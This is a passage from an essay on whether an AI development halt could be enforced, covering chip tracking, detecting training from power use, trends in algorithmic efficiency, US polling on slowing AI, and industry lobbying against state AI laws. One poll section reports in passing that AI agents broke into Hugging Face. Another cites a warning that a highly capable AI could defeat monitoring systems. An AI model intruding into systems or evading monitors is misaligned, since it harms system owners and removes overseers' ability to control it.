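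Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. The team chose 16 because that many H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters and submit a register of their locations and, where possible, serial numbers. The deadline looks optimistic, since the team itself expects in an appendix that the smallest clusters will take until the second year.

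A country that suspects another of hiding a site could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. But an executive council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft therefore gives the most protection from inspection to the two countries best able to cheat, although blocking an inspection would make a country look guilty, and each could still watch the other with satellites and spies.

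Penalties begin with each government punishing its own researchers. The council could demand extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a data centre, and the others would agree not to treat this as aggression. Scher and colleagues cite the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme as precedents. Such a threat might deter a small country, but it is hard to believe that the United States or China would bomb a data centre in the other country.

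The most radical part is the rule for research, which would ban work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on spreading training across many sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Governments would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in some organisations. The team estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier models. It concedes that a few people developing a different approach to AI on ordinary hardware would be much harder to notice.

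### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, think governments could track new chips because so few factories make them. They also think governments could control the chips they know about, if necessary by cutting the power. Finding hidden chips is harder, and gets harder as sites get smaller.

Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts. Removing that much heat takes cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten could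 not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a government deliberately concealed the site.

They also report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but around a million might remain unaccounted for. This is a practical problem, since smugglers have taken chips into China.

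In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) recommend tracking chips because they doubt that inspectors could find secret data centres. If every new chip went straight from the factory to a declared site, governments would have to search for hidden chips only once. A secret stock would also age, since companies typically replace AI chips after a few years, and its owner could not easily buy more.

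### Checking what known chips are doing

An operator could still break the rules at a declared data centre. Most proposals would let companies use their chips for inference (running a finished model) but not for large training runs. Inspectors would need to tell the two apart without learning trade or military secrets.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes six largely independent ways to verify compliance by projects that use thousands of chips for months. Security features inside the chips could record what they run. Devices on the network cables could intercept the data that chips exchange, and sensors could measure power use so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work. The other three methods rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Governments could start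 using these soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state whose employees are loyal or afraid. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the technical methods until engineers substantially improve them.

The most specific test so far looks for AI training in a site's power use. During training, thousands of chips repeat the same cycle in step, so the site's power use tends to rise and fall in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm even as its speed drifts. On simulated data, the program detected at least 96% of training runs whose operators did nothing to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs only a meter that takes two readings a second.

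Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle succeeded. At its strongest, this hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the program still caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small training experiments, it also took 93% to 267% more compute to get an equally good model. These results are encouraging, but a real data centre may produce messier data than a simulation, and a government would have time to develop other ways of hiding training.

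If inspectors do not trust any of these methods, they can have the chips switched off and watch to make sure they stay off. This already works, but *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that it would make restraint much more expensive by ending the income from running existing models.

More than two dozen researchers proposed a way to avoid that cost in October 2026. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, describe a "hardwired" pause of about ten years. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making chips that can only run approved ones, some of which could have a particular model's weights built into their circuits. Companies already make chips for specific models, but demand is low because better models appear so often, and a pause would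 remove that problem.

The changeover would take time, and inspectors would still have to monitor the old chips until it was complete. The new chips also would not stop people from using the approved models to help invent better training methods.

The table shows how far each part of a halt has got.

| Part of a halt | State of the evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finding large data centres | Demonstrated with satellite images, for sites that nobody tried to hide |
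| Tracking new chips | Partly practised through export controls, but no government has a complete register |
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | In long use at nuclear sites, untested for policing AI training |
| Detecting training from power use | Demonstrated in simulation |
| Monitoring through chips and network cables | Some components exist, but nobody has tested a full system against a hostile state |
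| Replacing training chips with inference-only chips | Some suitable chips exist, but the global changeover is only a proposal |
| Verifying a ban on AI research | Only on paper |

### The problem of falling compute requirements

Even a perfect register of chips becomes less useful as algorithms become more efficient. If a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today and efficiency improves threefold a year, after three years it will take 10²⁶ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still above the MIRI draft's ban threshold. At sixfold a year it will take 10²⁶ ÷ 6³, or about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is low enough that a developer could apply for permission to do the training legally.

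The next table shows how long clusters of different sizes would need to train this model at the speeds Scher and colleagues assume. It probably understates the time for the smallest clusters, which may not have enough memory.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Today | After three years at threefold | After three years at sixfold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 117 days | 4 days | 13 hours |
| 1,000 | 3.2 years | 43 days | 5 days |
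| 100 | 32 years | 1.2 years | 54 days |
| 16 | 200 years | 7.4 years | 11 months |

Today, a cheat who wanted to train this model within a few months would need a site about large enough for satellites to find. After three years, a much smaller site would be enough. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep outside a declared facility, could train the model within a year after about five years of threefold annual improvement, or three years of sixfold annual improvement.

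Estimates of the real rate vary. The threefold figure that Scher and colleagues use comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and others, who found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Their range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to an improvement of between 1.8 and 5.3 times a year. After three years, the same performance would need a sixth of the compute at the slow end of that range and less than a hundredth at the fast end. A 2020 OpenAI study of image recognition found a slower rate of about 1.7 times a year, while Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the rate had reached about four. Sixfold is therefore a pessimistic assumption, but not an absurd one. Progress also comes in jumps. Ho's group estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

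All these rates come from a period when companies were spending more on AI every year, and a halt might lower them. Researchers test whether a new method works at scale by trying it in a large training run, and a halt would make those runs illegal. Companies would have less reason to pay for the research, and many researchers would find other work. If efficiency improved by only 1.5 times a year, it would take about 13 years before 16 H100s could train the model within a year.

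On the other hand, a limit on compute gives anyone who wants better AI a strong reason to look for efficiency gains instead. Small experiments would remain legal, and AI models increasingly help with AI research. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, they thought existing models were not capable enough for that help to matter much, an assumption that is much less plausible now. Koopmanschap and Barten leave to future research the question of how much a research ban would slow the fall in compute requirements.

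Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are a further problem. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best of them were about a year behind the best closed models, and in October 2025, using a different measure, about three months behind. Governments could not recall copies already downloaded, so on the first day of a halt anyone with enough hardware could run a model only months behind the frontier. The MIRI draft would limit further training of such models to 10²³ FLOP to keep people from improving them, but 16 H100s could reach that limit in about ten weeks without inspectors present. If a closed model turned out to be dangerous, governments might have only a few months to stop developers from publishing an equivalent.

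### How long a halt could last

The best argument that governments could enforce a halt for some years rests on the scale of frontier training. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the group behind the hardwired pause write that going well beyond today's best models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Anyone violating the halt would have to hide those chips or disguise their use, and keep thousands of employees quiet. Reproducing today's models would become easier every year, but a treaty against superintelligence would fail only if someone got far beyond them. The group thinks a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient.

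The best argument against this concerns trust between governments more than engineering. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* notes that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspectors could determine whether a tremor was an earthquake or a bomb, but they could also spy. The two sides never agreed on a number and left underground tests out of the treaty. The problem is worse for AI, because a thorough check of a data centre might reveal valuable methods or military work, while a less intrusive one would leave doubts. Better analysis of the monitoring data would catch more cheating but also expose more secrets. Opponents of a treaty in either country could cite any remaining doubt as a reason to demand more inspections or withdraw.

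A new approach to AI that needs far less compute could also upset the arrangement without warning. Scher and Thiergart caution that monitoring systems may be very difficult to protect from a highly capable AI trying to defeat them. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are undecided whether the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the drawbacks, but they think their preferred way of slowing it will be impossible unless governments prepare now.

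A halt of a few years looks enforceable if the American and Chinese governments both want it and will accept switching off chips they cannot check. Without that willingness, no device on a network cable will be enough to enforce it. A halt of several decades is much more doubtful because it would depend on suppressing research, the part of the plan that governments are least able to verify.

### The surveillance objection

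Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy, and the MIRI draft contains much that people could resist. Checks on data centres mainly affect companies, but the research ban would limit what individuals may study, publish and teach, and governments would question them about their work. Baker and colleagues warn that even verifying data centres could hinder innovation and concentrate power. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that no single government could abuse the system.

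Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse parts of their agreement, but think continuing AI development is more dangerous. Without a halt, they argue, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence, with more power than any government has ever had. They add that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict the publication of nuclear research. This reply is persuasive only to someone who thinks superintelligence may arrive soon and that the agreement would stop it. Anyone who doubts either point would see the agreement as giving up some freedom now to avoid a speculative loss later.

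The amount of surveillance also depends on how long the halt lasts. By the team's reasoning, if improvement is threefold a year, the largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored would have to shrink to a third of its size every year to give the same protection. It would fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Ordinary computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter, and Scher and colleagues think that monitoring those might be impossible and would certainly be wrong. They want to restrict the thousands or tens of thousands of people they estimate can do frontier research, partly so that governments never have to monitor everyone's computers. A short halt could avoid both the research restrictions and the monitoring of ordinary computers by leaving the limit at 16 and accepting a smaller margin of safety each year.

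## Surveys: what the public says about slowing AI

A lasting halt would need government support, which in a democracy depends partly on voters. American polls give little support to the public form of the backlash objection, that voters would turn against anyone who called for restraint. When pollsters ask directly about pace, most people want AI to develop more slowly and fewer than one in ten want it to go faster. The share who want it to stop is harder to estimate, because answers depend on what would stop, for how long, and what other options the poll offers. The polls also don't show that many people care enough about AI to vote on it.

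### Four answers that news reports merge

People who are uneasy about AI can hold at least four different views:

- AI is developing too fast. This is a complaint and proposes no remedy.
- Companies should slow down.
- Companies should pause.
- Nobody should ever build superintelligence.

Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, reports that 70% of Americans under 30 want AI to slow down. But the pollsters, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked only whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed. Someone who answers "too fast" may want schools and laws to catch up without wanting engineers to slow down.

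*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of adults in an AP-NORC poll said AI was developing "too fast". AP-NORC questioned 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel between 24 and 28 September 2026. In February the figure was 63%, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Opinion seems hardly to have changed between the two polls, although in that time AI agents broke into Hugging Face and the heads of leading companies called for a slower pace. The two pollsters used different questions, so the comparison is rough. But Quinnipiac University, which asked the same question in March and September, also found little change in the share of Americans who expected AI to do them more harm than good.

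The table adds four other polls from 2026. The Fox News figures come from RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the Economist figure comes from Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The other two come from Digital Today's *Sanders says 97 percent of Americans want AI regulation*. AP-NORC's "about right" figure is from the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

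| Poll, 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fox News, January | 59% | 33% | 6% | – |
| Pew, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Semafor and Gallup, spring | 70% | – | – | – |
| Politico, spring | 44% | – | – | – |
| Economist/YouGov, May | 71% | – | – | – |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

The 27-point gap between the Politico and Economist polls is too large to be sampling error, and probably comes from differences in wording, answer options or who took part. Fox News asked about the use of AI, whereas most of the others asked about its development or advance. In March, 51% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI was developing faster than they had expected (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This is a different question from whether AI should slow down, since people can be pleased by something they did not expect.

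### From slowing to stopping

One of the earliest polls on what to do about AI dates from August 2023, five months after the open letter that asked laboratories to pause. YouGov surveyed 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. Vox reported that 72% of the voters among them preferred to slow AI down and 8% preferred to speed it up. It also wrote that calling for a slowdown had been "practically taboo" in the technology industry that spring. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the results showed that elite and popular opinion diverged. If he was right, insiders who feared a public backlash may have wrongly assumed that the public shared their colleagues' views.

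The 2025 Axios Harris 100 Poll used a weaker question. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress, while 23% preferred to move fast and risk mistakes. Because the question tied speed to the risk of mistakes, the result gives little idea of how much delay people would accept.

Quinnipiac offered a better choice in September 2026. It asked people which of four options for what American AI companies should do came closest to their own view. The first two figures below are from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the others are from an Egyptian news report, El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

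| What companies should do | Share of adults |
|---|---:|
| Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% |
| Slow down | 47% |
| Keep the current pace | 14% |
| Go faster | 5% |

In total, 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop, including 30% who chose stopping. Even that 30% looks high compared with a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults taken two weeks earlier. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few people thought AI should stop completely and that most preferred a slowdown. The two results are compatible because Quinnipiac's option applied only to powerful systems, and only until someone could evaluate their safety. Stopping completely, as CBS described it, is closer to what Joy meant by relinquishment. A moratorium appears to be far more popular than giving up AI.

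Campaigners' polls show much higher support for a pause. The Future of Life Institute paid for a survey of 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that nearly three-quarters of respondents favour slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds favour an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. In September 2026 the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that included a temporary pause. According to Common Dreams, 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

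The difference between 30% and 68% may come mostly from how the questions were asked. Quinnipiac asked for a first choice, while Data for Progress asked whether people would support or oppose one proposal, so those who preferred a slowdown could still support a pause. Quinnipiac's 30% would rise to 68% if about four-fifths of the people who chose "slow down" also accepted a pause. That is plausible, and it would mean that under a third of Americans prefer a pause but about two-thirds would accept one.

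### Never building superintelligence

Evidence about a permanent ban is more limited. In early September 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans, again for the AI Policy Institute. Vox reported that 63% of voters thought regulation should aim to "actively prevent" superintelligence. Daniel Colson, the institute's director, said he was a little surprised by how lopsided the answers were.

The bill in the Data for Progress poll, announced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar on 3 September 2026, would also permanently ban superintelligence. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office, it would pause advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. The pollsters put the pause and the ban in a single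 question, so respondents had to accept both or neither, and nobody can tell which they supported. Support was 63% among Republicans and 72% among Democrats.

All of these results on pauses and bans, except Quinnipiac's, came from groups that favour restraint or from a pollster sympathetic to the bill's sponsors. On slowing down, Quinnipiac and CBS found much the same as the AI Policy Institute, so the evidence of public support is strongest for this mildest measure. Superintelligence is also an unfamiliar idea, and many people who oppose it may be reacting to the pollster's description.

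### When the question mentions China

Several pollsters have asked voters about the race objection, with China as the rival. The AI Policy Institute worded it five ways in its September 2023 survey, and most voters rejected it each time. In one version, 67% wanted limits on how powerful AI models could become even if American companies risked falling behind China, and 14% disagreed.

The institute surveyed 1,040 Americans on the subject again in late June 2024. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving "as fast as possible to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". The wording favored the careful option, which included keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, while the only benefit listed for the fast option was being first. On a second, more balanced question, half the voters wanted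 the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, and 23% wanted it to build such a system as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage. Colson himself concluded that voters did not see stopping AI development as an option.

Pollsters with no stake in restraining AI have had similar results. In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between careful AI development and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, according to *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025). *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Change Research, 2026) reports that in April 2026 most voters preferred stricter rules, even at the risk of losing the American lead. El Balad reports that Quinnipiac found 81% put safety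 before staying ahead.

Yet in the same Quinnipiac poll, 69% also said it was important to keep competing with China in AI, and CBS found that most people thought the United States must develop AI faster than China does. Answers to other questions suggest the wish to compete is fairly mild. The Pew Research Center (2026) asked between 22 and 28 June 2026 how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in AI. Only 43% called it extremely or very important, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half thought the government should give high importance to competing with China, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control.

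People can want both a slower pace and an American lead without contradiction, unless America stops alone for long enough that China passes it. Voters who choose safety over the lead in a survey have not yet watched a rival overtake them, and support for a unilateral halt might fall quickly if that happened. However, Pew found that Americans were three times as likely to say China is more advanced in AI as to say the United States is, though many were unsure. For people who already think China leads, falling behind is not a new drawback of caution.

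### Wording, sponsors and the habit of agreeing

Some people tend to agree with any statement a pollster reads out, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence bias. It may have affected an Ipsos survey of March 2026, in which 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% felt that people need to keep up with its advance, according to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026). At least 42% therefore agreed with both statements. Someone who expects no slowdown and wants to be ready could consistently hold both views, but this group may also include people who would have agreed that AI needs to speed up. Pollsters can reduce the problem by asking people to choose between opposite statements, as Quinnipiac did.

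Wording and question order can also sway answers to questions that invite a simple yes. In September 2025, the advocacy group Demand Progress placed questions in Bullfinch Group's survey of 2,000 adults, *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025). One asked whether people believed AI could become dangerous, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users", and 63% said yes. Another asked whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before release. If Bullfinch asked the questions in the order it lists them, respondents had just been thinking about weapons and blackmail when they answered this one. Demand Progress' *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025) reports that 79% of voters supported requiring proof of safety, but only 57% supported more government oversight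 "even if it means slower AI progress".

The downside mentioned in the second question may not explain the whole 22-point difference, because people may like proof of safety more than they like government oversight. Quinnipiac mentioned the same downside when it asked about independent safety standards, and 86% still supported them. Mentioning danger could raise support. TIME reported in 2024 that 82% had told the AI Policy Institute they favored slowing down to account for the risk of a catastrophe, whereas Vox had reported 72% for slowing down. If the two figures come from separate questions, the reminder of catastrophe may have added ten points.

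Poll sponsors decide what to ask, how to describe the alternatives and which results to announce. The AI Policy Institute says in *New Polling* (2026) that its purpose is to educate policymakers and the public about the urgent need for oversight to reduce catastrophic risks from superintelligence. Its 2024 question about China seems worded to get a particular answer. But sponsorship is unlikely to explain the general demand for caution, because Fox News and Quinnipiac found it too.

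To measure the effect of an argument, researchers have to show it to a random part of the sample and compare those people's answers with everyone else's. Most of the polls above did not do this. In August 2025 the Program for Public Consultation (2025), a survey group at the University of Maryland, described both the benefits of AI and the fears about it before asking for people's views. This gave people something to reason with, but it does not show how much either side's case persuaded them unless other people answered without reading that case.

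In June 2018, the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran a true experiment in a YouGov survey of 2,000 American adults, published the next year in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. Some respondents read a nationalist argument for staying ahead of China in AI, some read that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, some read an appeal to common humanity, and the rest read no argument. All then said how far they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and that it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. Most of the messages had little effect, but people who read about the danger of war favoured cooperation over military investment, while the other groups supported the two about equally. The result fits the stag hunt described earlier, in which a belief in shared danger makes restraint more attractive. However, the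 experiment concerned military spending, and reading a short text once may not have a lasting effect.

### How much people care

A widespread opinion can still have little salience, meaning that it has little influence on how people vote or act. Few Americans seem to regard AI as a large part of their lives. In a poll taken from 29 May to 1 June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 19% expected AI to affect their lives a great deal, 33% some, 26% a little and 12% not at all. People who expect little effect are unlikely to change their vote over the speed of AI research, though they may well object to it in a poll.

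The worries that matter to people often differ from Joy's. Quinnipiac found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when it asked which was the greater concern, 52% named people using AI to do harm and 33% named AI agents acting on their own. RealClearPolling reports a poll in which 29% chose higher electricity bills as their biggest worry about AI, 24% chose blackouts and 21% chose job losses. A new power station or a retraining scheme might satisfy voters with those priorities without slowing AI research. CBS found that people who believed AI would take jobs also tended to be pessimistic about it in other respects. A broad movement for slower AI would therefore include many people with no particular interest in preventing superintelligence.

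Polls find more dislike of AI than confidence in those who might restrain it. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March 2026, 26% viewed AI favourably and 46% negatively (The Washington Times, 2026). Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but somewhat above the 2023 and 2024 levels. In a January Fox News poll, only 36% of voters were confident in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, much the same as the 39% in 2023. Many people who want AI to slow down evidently doubt that the government could manage it. This doubt is a popular version of the enforcement objection, and it may do more than any fondness for AI to keep supporters of restraint passive.

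Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. A voter who wants a slowdown may not know whom to vote for, though these figures don't show how people voted in November 2026.

In the same poll, 76% of Democrats said that AI was developing too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. The AI Policy Institute had found no difference between the parties on its question about careful development in 2024, before President Trump returned to office and began to argue against slowing down. The two questions are too different to show that opinion has polarised. If it has, a call for restraint could still provoke a backlash from one side, as people come to see it as the other party's cause. So far, most Republicans still lean towards caution.

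None of these polls measured public opinion of the advocates, and a voter can favour a slowdown but still find people who warn of extinction irritating. The figures rule out widespread hostility to the policy, at least in the United States, and make hostility to its supporters less likely.

### Other countries

An AI race involves more than one country, so opinion outside the United States matters too. In a January 2025 YouGov poll, 60% of Britons said they would outlaw AI that is smarter than people. This is close to the American results and has the same weakness, since the poll's sponsor, ControlAI, campaigns for such a ban.

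At the end of 2021 Ipsos asked adults in 28 countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 78% agreed, the highest share of any country, compared with 35% in the United States. Ipsos interviewed people online, and its Chinese respondents were more urban and educated than the population. The question was also about products, and someone who likes a translation app may still want limits on superintelligence. Even so, the gap is so wide that American opinion is a poor guide to Chinese opinion. Chinese opinion may also matter less, because the Chinese government could accept or refuse a limit without asking voters.

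### The baseline before 2023

Joy and his critics had almost no survey evidence about AI. The earliest large surveys in Europe were about robots. In 2012 the European Commission interviewed some 27,000 people across the European Union for its Eurobarometer survey. About 70% had a positive view of robots, which the interviewers illustrated with pictures of machines that help in the home or the factory. But 60% wanted to ban robots from caring for children, the elderly and disabled people. When the Commission asked about robots and AI together in 2017, 61% had a positive view, and 88% agreed that these technologies require careful management. The wording of that last question encourages agreement, since few people would oppose managing a technology carefully.

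Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey gives the best American baseline. They found that 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it, with most of the rest neutral or unsure. When they described machines able to do almost every economically relevant task better than a typical person, support fell to 31% and opposition rose to 27%. They asked whether people supported the technology, not how fast it should develop, so comparing their figures with those from 2023 doesn't show a trend. Still, opinion seems to have been milder and less settled before ordinary people could use chatbots.

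We can only guess how people would have answered a question about slowing AI in 2000. Most had probably never considered the matter, so a poll would mainly have recorded their reactions to what the interviewer told them. But they were not opposed to restraint in general. In 2001, about nine in ten Americans told Gallup that cloning human beings was morally wrong. This is evidence against Max More's claim that people would never agree to hold back, although cloning offered them far less than AI might.

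A campaign to restrain AI in the 2000s would therefore have been more likely to meet indifference than anger. Yudkowsky thought such campaigns need a public already willing to listen, and in 2006 he had little reason to think there was one. By August 2023, most American voters told pollsters they wanted AI development to slow down. Surveys cannot show whether an earlier campaign would have persuaded them sooner or whether they first had to see what AI could do.

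## Campaign money, lobbying and elections: the organised opposition to restraint

Advocates of restraint can have favourable polls and still face opposition from an industry with money at stake. After 2023, many of them feared that AI companies and investors would organise against them, and this partly happened. Companies and investors fought a safety bill in California, tried to override the laws that states passed later, and paid for campaigns against a politician who had written one of those laws. They were mostly opposing modest safety rules, because few politicians had proposed a halt. They won several fights, but laws still passed, and by the 2026 elections voters were angrier with the industry than with its critics.

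### Accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement of technologists who want AI to develop as fast as possible. It began online in 2022, before the open letter that asked for a pause, so the letter cannot have created it. One founder, Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, wrote under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. He and his co-authors argued that the growth of intelligence follows from the laws of thermodynamics, and that markets would guide it better than any central authority.

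Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, brought similar views to a much larger audience. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths from disease, accidents and war. His list of "patron saints" includes Beff Jezos and Ray Kurzweil, who had made much the same argument about cancer patients in 2000. The argument shows that delay does harm, but not that this harm exceeds the danger of going fast. Andreessen did not compare the two, and he listed "existential risk" among the names of what he called a campaign to demoralise society.

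In an essay that June, he had made two political arguments against restrictions. He said that companies that ask for regulation may want protection from competitors, and that China may come to dominate AI if America slows down. Opponents of later bills used both arguments.

### SB 1047

In February 2024 the Californian state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. In its final form, the bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut down models under their control, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules. The bill did not require developers to pause training larger models.

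OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and several Democratic members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047. OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that the federal government should set such rules. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li feared it would harm open research, because developers might stop publishing models if they were held responsible for how others used them. Other opponents warned that only the largest companies could afford to comply, which would leave a few companies in control of AI.

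The argument about open research was the most specific. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot shut down other people's copies. Wiener amended the bill to limit the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and to make anyone who spent over $10 million modifying a model responsible for the result. The argument about concentrated power was weaker against this bill because its threshold exempted small companies, although more companies would have crossed it as spending rose.

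Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models according to their size and cost, when a smaller model in a risky setting might be more dangerous. Someone who favours regulation could share that objection, so lobbying may not fully explain the veto.

Earlier warnings about extinction may have made the bill harder to pass. One sponsor was an offshoot of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Some opponents dismissed the bill as the work of "doomers". But the companies objected mainly to cost and legal liability, and would probably have done so whoever had written the bill.

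### The laws that passed and the attempts to override them

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's replacement, SB 53. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. It omits SB 1047's shutdown duty and does not require developers to withhold dangerous models, so that bill's opponents won on the points that might have restrained development most.

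In December 2025 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, which state assemblyman Alex Bores had co-written. Before signing, she negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. It takes effect in January 2027.

The industry's allies also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot repeal those laws.

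Supporters of a single national rulebook argue that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. This concern is reasonable and does not count against restraint, since an American halt would also need a national law. However, overriding state laws before Congress agrees on a replacement would leave companies with fewer rules. Whether to override them was still a key dispute between the industry's political groups in November 2026, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

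### Two networks of super PACs

Super PACs are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 to support light federal rules in place of state laws. Its largest donors include Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), it was modelled on Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry had used to punish critics and reward allies in both parties.

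The network's first advertisements suggest that its organisers doubted AI's appeal to voters. One advertisement, supporting the Texas Republican Chris Gober, never mentioned AI directly and spoke of investing in American technology to beat China (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Meta set up a separate super PAC, partly to oppose state regulation.

But AI companies and their executives also funded the other side. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded Public First to support candidates who wanted stricter rules. Its affiliate Public First Action has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Sledge adds that Anthropic gave its money on condition that none of it go to elections, while Amodei personally gave $1 million. The industry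 was therefore divided, although the fear of a backlash usually assumes that it would act together.

### The defeat of Alex Bores

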